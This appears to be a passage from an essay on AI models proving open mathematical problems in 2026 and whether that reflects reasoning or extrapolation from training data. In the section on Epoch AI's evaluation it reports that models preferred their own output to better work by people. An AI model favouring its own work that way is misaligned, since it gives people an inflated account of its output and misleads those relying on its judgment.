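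The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October is even harder to describe as a recombination. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for many years, found the paper almost unreadable and its citations often irrelevant. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which Moshkovitz writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information so that a few checks reveal errors. The proof uses neither of the field's two standard codes, the long code and the short code. These were first impressions from the night of the release, but Moshkovitz knew the existing constructions very well.

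People and the model shared the work more evenly on the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that used random choices, and a deterministic one whose running time was linear apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic algorithm that removes this factor. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", in a passage quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). They then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Their statement establishes the source of the ideas, but not how far those ideas depart from earlier algorithms.

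### Failed attempts, agents and encouragement

Wood warned in May that famous successes leave out the times a model produced a wrong proof. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives a rough success rate. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on these results and the next day withdrew three, all in algebraic geometry, because of a sign error. Maier notes that none of the three had a computer-checked proof.

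The 9% is not comparable to pass@1 because it includes partial progress, and one prompt can start a long process with many internal attempts. It also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Still, a single prompt leaves little room for a person to guide the model towards a solution, so people can't have supplied the key ideas for most of the 372.

The cost can also be modest. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. The tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per problem, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model.

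Anthropic gives a more detailed account of a result that took much more work. In a post updated in August 2026, Anthropic describes how a staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This hypothesis states that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. The model didn't prove it, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. (Anthropic and Alpöge have since proved the hypothesis itself.)

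The model first tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. After the staff member told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Anthropic lists what they did:

| Role | Copies |
|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped to write the first draft | 2 |

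The whole effort produced 31 million tokens. The staff member mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped the model overcome its initial doubts. The result combines recent papers by two groups of mathematicians with a paper from 2000 by Enrico Bombieri. Anthropic describes the decisive step as treating zeros on and off the line in one space.

This account suggests two ways to get more out of a model without further training. One is to run many copies and have some check the others, which turns a low success rate per attempt into a usable result. The other is to keep a model working after it would have stopped. A base model has neither advantage in an ordinary pass@k test, where its attempts are separate and limited in length.

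### New theorems as extrapolation

A defender of the in-context-learning account can argue that even a theorem nobody had proved might be within reach of extrapolation, since the mathematicians' own descriptions show the results drawing on existing mathematics. The unit distance proof needed class field towers, the Jacobian counterexample can be explained in terms of multiplying polynomials, and the result on zeros combines existing papers. All of that material was available for training. Wood adds that a human author who failed to cite closely related work would seem to have found the ideas independently, but a model is in some sense familiar with the whole literature.

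Gowers offers a way to make "within reach" more precise. The difficulty of a proof depends on how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k bits of information, and working out the proof from them takes time t, the difficulty is roughly:

2ᵏ + t

The first term reflects that an expert without hints could try every possibility. Ten bits give about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits give about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers, who also consulted Sawin, guesses that the complete list would be fairly short. If so, a model with a very wide knowledge of mathematics could find the proof by trying many possibilities, without especially deep insight.

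On this measure, the defender would claim that models can find proofs that need few hints but not ones that need many. That claim can be tested, unlike the claim that everything a model writes extrapolates from something. Nobody has estimated how long a list of hints the autumn results would need. A code unlike the two standard ones, or a 111-page argument for a lower bound that experts had thought far out of reach, would seem to need a longer list than the unit distance proof. Gowers expected in May that models would soon solve problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

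Even so, the newest proofs still use old methods. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, settling a question open since the late 1970s. From a first look, Aaronson judged that the two proofs use similar techniques, combining a highly non-trivial form of compression with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. If the two companies' models worked independently, the similarity suggests that the literature they both learned from strongly influenced which methods they tried.

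The trouble with the defence is that "extrapolation" would have to include finding a connection between distant fields that specialists had overlooked, pursuing a disproof against expert opinion, and sustaining an argument of more than a hundred pages. The unit distance proof also fits Bonial and colleagues' description of Apply, the level they think language models cannot reach. An account that accepts these results as extrapolation can still be right about where the knowledge came from, but it no longer rules out research-level reasoning or the long-range planning that such research involves.

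### Research without a checkable answer

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. When graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

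GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, so a general inability to go beyond familiar ideas cannot explain its results at Epoch. Mathematical problems have exact criteria for a solution, and a proof is either valid or not. The tasks used in training with verifiable rewards are similarly checkable. Epoch's tasks require more judgment, including about which findings matter and when a first attempt is good enough. Context-directed extrapolation predicts that gains from training will transfer unevenly, with large gains on checkable problems and smaller gains elsewhere.

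Reliance on first attempts also contrasts with Tsimerman's remark that AI systems can keep exploring difficult territory for longer than mathematicians. The model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis stopped after 650 failed ideas, then continued because a person told it to. Some of the persistence in the mathematical results may therefore come from prompts or from how developers organize many agents, and may be missing when a user simply assigns a task.

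The comparison is limited because Epoch required work of professional quality on every task, whereas a model that fails on nine out of ten open problems can still produce hundreds of new results. A mathematician with a 9% success rate on famous open problems would be extraordinary, but might not be good at other professional work, such as writing a report on data centres.

### The missing tests on base models

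None of these results shows what reinforcement learning added, because a system that solves an open problem combines pretraining, several kinds of further training, a large amount of computation and sometimes many agents that check each other's work. The laboratories do not publish the same tests on their base models. After verifying the unit distance proof, OpenAI investigated how often its reasoning models solve the problem with different amounts of computation, but these figures cannot show whether the base model would ever have found the construction.

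The Jacobian counterexample would make a good test of this. A laboratory could sample a very large number of candidate maps from a base model whose training data ended before July 2026. A program could calculate each map's determinant and look for different points that the map sends to the same place, so nobody would have to judge the quality of a chain of thought. A lucky guess is practically impossible. The laboratory would then repeat the test after each stage of training, with the same prompts, tools and total computation. If the base model produced even a few counterexamples, reinforcement learning would have made a rare success more common. If only the later models produced any, the result would show at which stage the solution came within practical reach.
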